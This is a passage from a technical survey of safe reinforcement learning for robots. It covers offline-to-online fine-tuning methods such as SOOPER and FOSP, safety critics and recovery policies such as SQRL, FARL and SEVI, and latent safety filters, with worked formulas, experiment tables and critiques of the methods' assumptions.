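| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39.0 | 1.3 / 0.0 | 1.5 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 0.9 |

Marvel finished within the cost limit on all six tasks and usually earned the most reward. Its success on AntCircle is weak, because the sequence model CDT earned a reward of 221.6 there after offline training, though at a cost of 54.7. Marvel's ant probably kept its cost low by barely moving. On AntRun, a task outside the table, Marvel hardly improved reward or cost.

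The final scores also leave out violations during learning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that costs can spike when fine-tuning begins. In one simulated test on CarRun, Marvel started from a BEAR-lag policy with a cost of 17.0, which was within the limit. The cost was 60.0 after 100 updates, or 300 episodes, and ended at 19.2. On a real car, the controller would have responded only after the collisions had happened.

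Better starting values also can't fix weaknesses in the online algorithm. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and colleagues, 2026) attributes violations by algorithms that reuse old data, such as SAC-lag, to biased cost estimates and exploration that ignores cost. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports that CPO, another standard algorithm for constrained problems, settled at 0.96 falls per episode on a Go1 task with a limit of 0.05.

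### Fine-tuning through a learned world model

Marvel learns directly from new episodes. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of real trials by training a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short description of the state and predicts the next state, reward and cost. The policy trains on this model's predictions, much as in MOPO, and FOSP adds each real run to the model's training data.

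During offline training, FOSP estimates the probability u that the policy will avoid every violation from the present state onwards. It then weights each recorded action by

u × exp(10 × reward advantage) + (1 − u) × exp(−10 × cost advantage)

When u is near 1, the most weight goes to actions that earn more reward than usual, and when it is near 0, to actions that reduce cost. FISOR similarly distinguishes feasible from infeasible states, but switches abruptly between seeking reward and reducing cost.

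For fine-tuning, FOSP freezes the offline policy and trains a second one. At each step, both policies propose an action. Each action's score is its estimated reward minus its estimated cost, with each divided by its largest possible value. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(score/temperature), and the paper lists a temperature of 10. If rewards are never negative, scores lie between −1 and 1, so the largest possible difference gives the higher-scoring action only a 55% chance. If the code multiplies by 10 instead of dividing, a lead of 0.1 gives it a 73% chance. Either way, the robot will sometimes take the lower-scoring action, and no estimated cost is high enough to rule an action out.

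In simulation, FOSP's fine-tuning raised the reward and lowered the cost on all five navigation tasks, which used camera images as input. When the robot had to push an object to a goal, for example, the reward rose from 4.0 to 13.2 and the cost fell from 18.1 to 0.1. The final reward averaged 16.6 and the final cost 0.54. DreamerV3, a world-model method that ignores costs, had a reward of 20.8 and a cost of 171.1.

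Training on mostly safe data produced a policy that earned high rewards but often broke the constraints, while training on mostly unsafe data produced one that was too cautious. Cao and colleagues attribute both results to the world model, which predicts costs poorly when one kind of outcome dominates its training data. This supports the earlier concern that logs of careful operation are a poor basis for estimating danger.

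The real robot was a Franka arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles in a 25-centimetre square. An operator recorded 200 runs by remote control, 50 of which included contact with an obstacle. The researchers then changed the shape of the obstacles, the shape of the target or the number of obstacles, and fine-tuned the policy for 40 steps on each new task. They counted successes and collisions in 20 tests at each stage. The table gives the results for two of the three tasks.

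| Task | Success before | Collisions before | Success during | Collisions during | Success after | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 45% | 40% | 65% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The offline policy was clearly unsafe on the new tasks, and fine-tuning made it safer. But the arm still hit an obstacle in 4 of 20 tests on each of these two tasks, and with so few tests the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%. The collisions during fine-tuning were tolerable because the obstacles were small blocks on a table, but they would not be if the arm were hitting someone's hand.

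Engineers could also shift control gradually from the old, safe policy to the new one. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) tested a fixed schedule for this, and violations became frequent as the safe policy's share fell. A fixed schedule doesn't adjust to the robot's situation or to whether the new policy is ready. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) instead checks for risky actions at each step and replaces them with those of a separate recovery policy.

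### Handing control back before the limit is reached

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, keep the old policy as a fallback and test every new action before the robot takes it. Their method, SOOPER, lets the new policy act only if

cost so far + pessimistic future cost < limit

The future cost includes the cost of the proposed action and assumes the fallback acts from then on. With discounting, later costs count for less in both terms. Suppose the limit is 10 and the run has accumulated a cost of 6. If the pessimistic future cost is 3, the total is 9 and the new policy acts. If it is 5, the total is 11 and the fallback takes over for the rest of the run.

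CAPS uses a similar budget to choose among fixed policies, whereas SOOPER's new policy keeps changing as it learns. SOOPER also hands over control at a different point from the method of Zubia and colleagues, in which the guide took control only after the first violation.

To calculate the future cost, SOOPER trains several networks to predict the next state. It adds a penalty to the cost of each step in proportion to how much the networks disagree, as SPiDR does with simulators. In the example above, a predicted cost of 2 plus penalties of 3 gives a total of 5, which blocks the action. Once more data reduces the penalties to 1, the total falls to 3 and the action is allowed. SOOPER can therefore permit more actions as it gathers data, without any change to the limit.

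The new policy trains inside the learned model, where it can try dangerous actions without harm. Two changes to the reward shape what it learns:

- A simulated run ends wherever the fallback would take over, and the final reward is a low estimate of what the fallback would earn from there. If the fallback would earn 4 and a safe detour 7, the policy learns the detour.
- States where the networks disagree earn a bonus, so the policy seeks out useful data.

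Without the early endings, the policy got no signal that it was triggering the fallback, and costs stayed high in tests on two tasks.

The safety proof follows the run step by step. Handing control to the fallback at the start is safe by assumption. Whenever an action passes the test, the estimate includes the cost of handing over immediately afterwards. If the next action fails, the fallback takes over at a cost the previous test allowed for.

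This check keeps the average cost over many runs within the limit, but an individual run can still exceed it. Suppose a run has accumulated a cost of 6, and the next action is equally likely to lead to a state with a future cost of 1 or one with a future cost of 5. The average future cost is 3, which gives an expected total of 9, and the action passes. If the run reaches the second state, its total cost is 11, which is over the limit even though the fallback took over immediately.

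A second theorem bounds the total reward lost over N episodes, compared with the best safe policy. This loss grows no faster than Γ^(7/2) × √N, where Γ measures how much the data could still reveal about the dynamics. The bound guarantees that the average loss per episode shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), a condition that is easier to meet for smooth motion than for abrupt contact.

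### From recorded data to a real car

In the simulated offline test, Wendl and colleagues recorded two million transitions of a robot moving between goals while avoiding hazards. They used this log to train a cautious starting policy with MOPO and a Lagrange multiplier, and the policy met the safety limit. SOOPER then improved the policy online and stayed within the limit throughout. It outperformed the other methods, which all started from the same policy and included two standard algorithms for constrained problems and SAILR, an earlier method with a backup policy.

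SOOPER also stayed within the limit on five simulated tasks where the physics differed between the starting policy's training and deployment. It remained safe with random errors of up to 0.25 added to commands on a scale from −1 to 1.

A fallback that can do the task is more useful than one that only stops the robot. Another simulated test halved the radius of the goal and compared SOOPER with a method that braked whenever it detected danger. Both were safe, but the braking method learned more slowly. Policies trained from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even when SOOPER's fallback kept them safe.

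The hardware test used nearly the same race-car task as SPiDR, with tyres as obstacles. The car receives 60 commands per second, and both its controls and its position measurements are delayed. The starting policy came from a simulator. Over five runs with different random seeds, learning on the real car roughly doubled the reward, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout.

The test most relevant to offline learning is in an appendix. The researchers ran the simulator-trained policy on the real car and recorded 25,000 transitions, about ten minutes of driving. They trained a new policy on this log with MOPO, penalising both reward and cost for uncertainty, and used the new policy as SOOPER's starting policy and fallback. In five repetitions, the car's performance again improved while its average cost stayed within the limit.

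This test is good evidence that engineers can use a small log of real-world data to train a policy that keeps learning safely. But it depended on an earlier controller that could already drive the car without serious damage, as the A1 experiment depended on one that could walk. The log also came from the same car on the same task, so the test does not show that data from a different machine would produce a safe fallback. The published curves average the five repetitions, so one repetition could have exceeded the limit even if the average did not.

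### What the guarantee assumes

SOOPER's guarantee requires that the real dynamics be among the models considered plausible before online learning begins, and that the fallback meet the cost limit under all of those models from the usual starting states. SOOPER's rule cannot make up for an unsafe fallback. The CPQ policy on CarRun, for example, had a cost of 72 against a limit of 20, so if it were the fallback, SOOPER would hand control to a policy that itself breaks the limit.

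Finding a safe fallback is therefore still an offline problem, and it is as hard as estimating cost from a log. Wendl and colleagues found that MOPO with a multiplier produced suitable policies in their tests, but this does not prove safety under every plausible model. They also trained three fallbacks with different degrees of caution, and SOOPER reached good performance from each. Starting with a more cautious fallback thus seems to have little effect on final performance, although the robot works less well while it learns.

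The uncertainty estimates must also be calibrated, meaning that with high probability, the true next state lies within a stated range of the prediction for every state and action at once. Suppose the networks predict a speed of 1.0 m/s with a range of 0.9 to 1.1, but the car reaches 1.3 on a wet patch. The pessimistic cost of 3 may then be lower than the true cost. If the true cost is 8, an action that passed the test with a total of 9 has an expected total of 14.

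In practice, SOOPER uses the spread of its networks' predictions as the range. Networks trained only on dry floors can make very similar predictions about a wet floor and all be wrong. SPiDR's simulators can fail in the same way when they all leave out the same effect. New data help only after the car has reached the wet patch. The theory also keeps only models that fit the data from every earlier episode, so if a tyre wears down, the remaining models may no longer include the true dynamics.

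The size of the penalty also differs between theory and practice. The theorem multiplies the disagreement by

C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √m) × β/σ

where C is at least the largest cost of a single step, m is the number of state variables, β sets the width of the confidence range and σ is the noise in the dynamics. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, m = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, the multiplier is 5,940. A disagreement of only 0.001 would then add almost 6 to the cost of every step, and the fallback would take over almost immediately under a limit of 10. The experiments treat the multiplier as an adjustable setting. On a task with a pole on a cart, higher values kept the cost within the limit more reliably and lower ones earned more reward. The success on the car is therefore evidence for the method as tuned and does not confirm that the theorem applied to it.

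Other assumptions of the rule don't fully hold for the car. Like SPiDR's theory, the rule requires a cost without sudden jumps, but the cost jumps when the car hits an obstacle. The rule also needs an accurate running total of costs, as CAPS does.

Wendl and colleagues name two problems for future work: limits that must hold with high probability in particular states, and learning without resets between runs. The second matters for any robot that works continuously, because once the fallback takes over, it stays in control until the run ends. A delivery robot that never resets would stop using its new policy after the first handover.

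## Safety critics and recovery policies trained before deployment

SOOPER's fallback has to be a complete policy that can finish a run within the cost limit. Other methods instead reuse a safety critic, which estimates the risk that an action leads to a violation. Engineers can keep the critic while the task policy changes. For example, a critic that has learned which movements make a robot fall at walking pace could be reused while the robot learns to run. Many of these methods add a recovery policy, which takes over to steer the robot away from a predicted violation.

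### Two methods from 2020

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, proposed this kind of transfer with a method called SQRL. The robot first trains where failures are tolerable, for instance in a simulator, and then learns a new task while the critic blocks risky actions. The critic learns the risk

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × (average of Q_risk(s′, a′))

where c is 1 if the state s is a violation and 0 otherwise. The factor (1 − c) stops the count at the first violation, so the result is a probability, discounted by how far ahead the violation lies. With γ_risk = 0.9, an action that has a 50% chance of causing a fall two steps later has a risk of 0.5 × 0.9² ≈ 0.41.

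The average covers the actions a′ that the policy picks afterwards, so the same action can be riskier under a reckless policy than under a careful one. A critic trained on a reckless policy's runs would overestimate the danger of careful actions. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which it already blocks actions above a risk threshold. On the new task, the robot samples several actions, discards those above the threshold and chooses among the rest. If none is left, it takes the least risky one.

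In simulation, a small four-legged robot that could already walk at 0.3 m/s learned to walk at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time while learning with the safety critic, and about three times as often without it. On a harder task, turning a cube with a robot hand, SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but an algorithm without a safety critic became better at turning it.

SQRL's safety guarantee assumes that the critic is exact, that every safe state has a safe action, and that the pre-training data cover all the states and actions encountered in the new task. The last assumption is hard to satisfy in transfer because a new task usually requires new behaviour.

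Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use the same critic to switch between two policies:

run the task policy's action if Q_risk(s, a) ≤ ε; otherwise run the recovery policy's action

The task policy learns only to maximise reward, and the recovery policy learns to minimise Q_risk, the critic's estimate of risk. The recovery policy replaces any action whose estimated risk exceeds ε, so with ε = 0.3 it replaces an action with a risk of 0.41. The researchers pre-trained both the critic and the recovery policy on violations they caused deliberately. In navigation tasks, a script steered the robot towards the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task where an arm had to pull one block from among others, they guided the gripper to the block and added noise to its movements so that blocks were likely to topple.

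On the block task, 1,000 recorded transitions were enough for good performance, and smaller logs gave clearly worse results. Skipping pre-training did much more harm than pre-training the critic and recovery policy and then freezing them, which supports training both before deployment.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also tested the method on a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to bring its tool within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles. Over three runs, the method's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method. But in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. Either the critic had detected the danger too late for the recovery policy to escape it, or the recovery policy produced the wrong movements, so a more accurate critic would not necessarily have prevented those violations.

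### Looking a few steps ahead

FARL, the method of *Failure-Aware RL*, replaces the critic's single estimate with a short forecast. It starts from three kinds of demonstrations:

- Task demonstrations show the robot doing its job and pre-train the task policy.
- Recovery demonstrations show the robot escaping from near-failures and train the recovery policy.
- Failure demonstrations end in accidents. Together with the task demonstrations, they train a world model that predicts the next states and whether each step is a violation.

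Before each action, the world model simulates the next few steps and adds up the predicted violations, discounting later ones. If the predictions for three steps are 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3, and the discount factor is 0.9, the total is 0.02 + 0.09 + 0.243 ≈ 0.35, so with a threshold of 0.2 the recovery policy would take over. The world model and the recovery policy stay frozen while the task policy learns. The forecast can still adapt because the current task policy supplies the action at each simulated step, whereas a frozen Q_risk has no such link to the current policy.

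The researchers built FailureBench, a set of four simulated tasks with failures that would require a person to step in, such as a ball rolling out of reach or an arm hitting a vase. Over a million steps of fine-tuning per task, FARL had 43.6% fewer failure episodes on average than Uni-O4, the same learning algorithm without the safety components. The researchers also replaced parts of FARL to see which ones mattered. The table gives the number of failure episodes.

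| Task | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic | With planning instead of a recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Shoot a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Both the forecast and the learned recovery policy helped most with the rolling ball. The differences on the vase task were smaller than the spread between training runs. Even with every component, the robot failed hundreds or thousands of times per task, which would be unacceptable on hardware.

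Three standard algorithms for constrained problems earned lower returns than FARL when they fine-tuned the same pre-trained policy. FARL's final returns ranged from 1,227 to 4,594 across the four tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a Lagrange multiplier, reached between 269 and 544. P3O, which adds a penalty for cost, reached between −279 and 599, and CPO between −995 and 693. The researchers suspect that these algorithms pull the policy away from what it learned offline. A badly chosen starting multiplier, the problem Chen and colleagues found on BallCircle, could also have hurt PPO-Lagrangian. The comparison reports only returns, and a policy that barely moves can earn little while rarely failing, so the results do not show whether the three algorithms failed more or less often than FARL.

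The real-robot experiments used a Franka arm on three tasks: pushing a "fragile" object around a wall, pushing an object past a flower that a person kept moving, and kicking a ball on uneven turf. Recording all three kinds of demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task. Each method then trained for 50 episodes on each task, and FARL had 73.1% fewer failures on average. This figure counts every step spent in a failed state, so one long scrape along the wall counts many times, and the number of episodes with a failure may have fallen by a different amount.

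The paper also reports that FARL improved performance by 11.3% over its own starting returns. Uni-O4 gained about 15% by the same measure, but it started lower and finished below FARL on two of the three tasks. The safety components therefore seem to have done little harm to performance, but these results don't show that they made learning faster.

The paper proves that replacing risky actions also raises reward if safe actions are already better for the task than risky ones. That assumption is reasonable when a failure ends the episode, but it would not hold for a serving robot that saves time by taking corners fast and rarely drops a dish.

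### When the risk estimate lacks evidence

A low risk estimate can mean that an action is safe or that the critic has never seen anything like it. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, designed a critic to tell these cases apart. For each state and action it outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β, from which SEVI computes

risk = 1/(1 + exp(−m))

uncertainty = β/(ν(α − 1))

Here ν measures how much evidence supports the estimate. Training penalises a high ν when the critic's prediction is far off. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold, and it returns control once both are below their thresholds for the task policy's proposed actions.

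For a USB insertion task, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. If m = −1.4, the risk is about 0.2. With α = 3, β = 1 and ν = 2, the uncertainty is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25, so the action goes ahead. If ν falls to 0.5, the uncertainty rises to 1 and the recovery policy takes over, even though the estimated risk is the same.

Shithil and Liu chose the two risk thresholds that best separated safe from unsafe actions in 50 successful and 50 failed runs. The threshold of 0.65 is therefore not meant as an acceptable level of risk, although read literally it would allow an action with a 60% chance of an immediate violation. Changing both thresholds by 20% changed the final success rate on this task by less than 5%, but Shithil and Liu do not report the effect on the number of unsafe events.

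In the USB task, a Franka arm had to insert the connector into a motherboard without entering forbidden areas or pressing too hard. Each method learned on the real arm in three separate three-hour sessions. Success was measured over 50 attempts with the final policy.

| Method | Success | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| SERL (no safety layer) | 71% | 56 |
| SAC with a penalty on cost | 70% | 37 |
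| SQRL-style critic with recovery policy | 68% | 35 |
| SEVI, triggered by risk only | 66% | 32 |
| SEVI | 83% | 15 |

The SQRL-style method used SEVI's recovery policy, so the difference in their results comes from how each decides when to intervene. With only the risk trigger, SEVI did about as well as the SQRL-style method, so nearly all the improvement came from the uncertainty trigger. Unsafe events still occurred once every 12 minutes on average, with 15 in three hours. The improvement over the SQRL-style method was smaller in simulation, with 30% fewer unsafe events when removing a block from a stack and 13% fewer when fitting a nut onto a peg.

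### What the critic misses in a changed scene

These online results come from the setting SEVI was trained for. In a separate test, Shithil and Liu changed the scene and checked whether the critic could still recognise unsafe runs. For the USB task, they added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables. For the simulated tasks, they changed camera angles or object positions. The task and the definition of danger stayed the same. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two percentages in each row, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

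| Task | Scene | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | familiar | 92% | 94% | 0.93 |
| Block | changed | 73% | 88% | 0.80 |
| Nut | familiar | 66% | 83% | 0.75 |
| Nut | changed | 48% | 83% | 0.65 |
| USB | familiar | 82% | 86% | 0.84 |
| USB | changed | 57% | 91% | 0.74 |

In the changed USB scene, the critic missed 43% of the unsafe runs. It also accepted more of the safe runs than before the change, which is surprising because an uncertainty trigger should raise more alarms in unfamiliar surroundings. Balanced accuracy hides this shift because it weights missed violations and false alarms equally, although a missed violation is usually far worse when a robot works near people.

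Shithil and Liu measured how far the critic's internal features were from those of familiar runs. When the scene changed, this distance rose from an average of about 1.2 to more than 8.5. A separate check on the distance could have stopped the robot or alerted a person, even when the critic's outputs did not indicate danger.

SEVI still had the best balanced accuracy of the methods tested in the changed USB scene. The SQRL-style critic scored 0.58 and an ensemble of five critics scored 0.64. However, SEVI accepted 91% of the safe runs with both triggers and only 64% with the risk trigger alone. With the same critic and risk threshold, a second trigger can only add alarms, so the critic or the threshold must have differed between the two versions. That difference may account for some of the gain in accuracy.

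Nobody has measured how many unsafe events SEVI would allow while learning in the changed scene. If its recovery policy worked perfectly but took over only in runs the critic flags, 43% of the runs that would otherwise be unsafe would still end in a violation.

### How far the judgement of danger has transferred

In the FARL and SEVI experiments, the critic stayed in use across many versions of the task policy, but the robot and the task stayed the same. Both systems also needed data from failures on the target task. For FARL, operators steered the real arm into the failures they expected it to have. For SEVI, people marked the first moment of failure in each real run, and every later step counted as unsafe in training. SEVI's recovery policy needed another 200 demonstrations for the USB task.

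A further experiment suggests how much failure data a single hazard can require. The arm tended to get stuck between two video ports on the motherboard. Shithil and Liu recorded 200 runs in which this happened and trained critics on 20, 100 or all 200 of them. Uncertainty about new runs into the same gap fell with each increase in data, so the estimate does respond to missing data. But the runs cover only one gap on one board, and a different motherboard would have other places where the arm could get stuck.

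Most of the evidence for transfer to a new task therefore still comes from SQRL, which was tested in simulation on harder versions of the original tasks. *Failure-Aware RL* proposes pre-training large failure models on many tasks and robot bodies, but does not test the idea.

Logs of careful operation contain few failures. Engineers can make up for this by causing failures deliberately, but only when the failures do little harm and take only minutes to fix, such as a toppled block or a jammed connector. They can't make a robot arm strike people to collect data. They could use a padded dummy or a simulator instead, but differences between the substitute and a real person would add another source of error.

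### Filters that check whether failure is still avoidable

Q_risk depends on what the policy does next, so it may be inaccurate if engineers reuse the critic with a different policy. Latent safety filters avoid this by checking whether *any* sequence of actions could still prevent a failure, much as FISOR does with its feasible states. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) does this inside a world model trained on camera images. A classifier recognises images that show a failure, and a Bellman backup like FISOR's, with the signs reversed, carries this information to earlier states. The resulting value V is negative where the robot can no longer avoid failing. In one simulated run, V became negative at step 14, when two blocks began to tip, while the classifier recognised a failure only at step 28, when they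 had fallen over. The filter takes over if the proposed action would bring V close to zero.

In the hardware test, a Franka arm lifted an open bag of Skittles, and any spilled sweet counted as a failure. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets. They then used the same filter with a human operator and with two cloned policies. One policy had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which the opening was sealed. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and 3 of those 4 runs spilled only one sweet. The other policy was already careful, and the filter did not interfere with it.

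The filter also worked with bags of a different colour and on a black tablecloth. When the researchers replayed a lift known to cause spills, the filter failed to prevent them with two varieties of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and whose contents have different weights. With one of these, it began to intervene before the spill, but its correction did not work. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, but the world model had no data on how they move.

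Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn a comparable value B from a fixed log, using the robot's measured state instead of images. B is negative in states from which the robot will fail. The filter changes a proposed command as little as possible while keeping

rate of change of B ≥ −B

If B is 0.2, it may fall by at most 0.2 per second. If a command would lower B by 0.5 per second, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that lowers B by at most 0.2 per second. As B approaches 0, so does the permitted rate of decrease, so the robot slows down before it reaches the boundary.

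To avoid evaluating unrecorded actions, V-OCBF learns B with IQL's lopsided loss. But it applies the loss directly to recorded outcomes, including those that were good only by luck. Tayal and colleagues found that this affected results when they raised τ from 0.9 to 0.99 on a simulated hopping robot with a speed limit. The average cost rose from 0 to 0.27 and the reward fell.

In their main test, a simulated vehicle had to avoid an obstacle. A cloned policy was safe in 48.9% of episodes on its own and in 98.3% with the filter, compared with 95.8% for FISOR. The filter uses a learned dynamics model to predict how a command will change B. With the true dynamics, 99.5% of episodes were safe, which suggests errors in the learned model caused most of the remaining failures. Random noise of up to 20% on the commands made little difference, but such noise tends to cancel out over time. Tayal and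 colleagues did not test changes such as a heavier vehicle or worn brakes, which would bias every prediction in the same direction. All their experiments were in simulation.

### What the guarantees assume

V-OCBF guarantees that a robot in a safe state will still be safe one step later, provided that the learned barrier function B and its predicted rate of change are exact. The guarantee also requires that commands have a proportional effect on the robot's motion and that the dynamics vary smoothly from state to state. They do not vary smoothly when a foot or gripper makes contact. Tayal and colleagues state that the learned B is not a verified certificate.

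Nakamura and colleagues assure the safety of latent safety filters only relative to the data used to train the world model and the failure classifier. When they trained a simulated car's world model without any right turns, the filter became too cautious and treated a crash as unavoidable if only a right turn could prevent it. Leaving failures out of the data can instead make the filter miss danger. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a world model trained without examples of a car entering one of two forbidden areas. When it simulated the car driving in, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so the filter treated the move as safe.

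*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter is also limited by its image encoder, because it can distinguish only what the encoder keeps. If the encoder discards visual information about steam, the filter cannot tell scalding soup from cold soup. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify a new hazard with an image, without retraining the filter. It prepares for this by treating images from the world model's training data as possible hazards, so it offers less assurance for hazards unlike those images.

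Seo and colleagues extend the filter to also count it as a failure when the world model's predictions are too uncertain. They measure this uncertainty by the disagreement between several networks and set the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data. Their system, UNISafe, protected a Franka arm while a person used it to play Jenga. The training data did not include most of the ways the tower can fall.

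The conformal guarantee limits false alarms by ensuring that the filter recognises familiar situations as familiar with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. It does not guarantee that the filter will catch any minimum share of unfamiliar situations, because the held-out data contain none.
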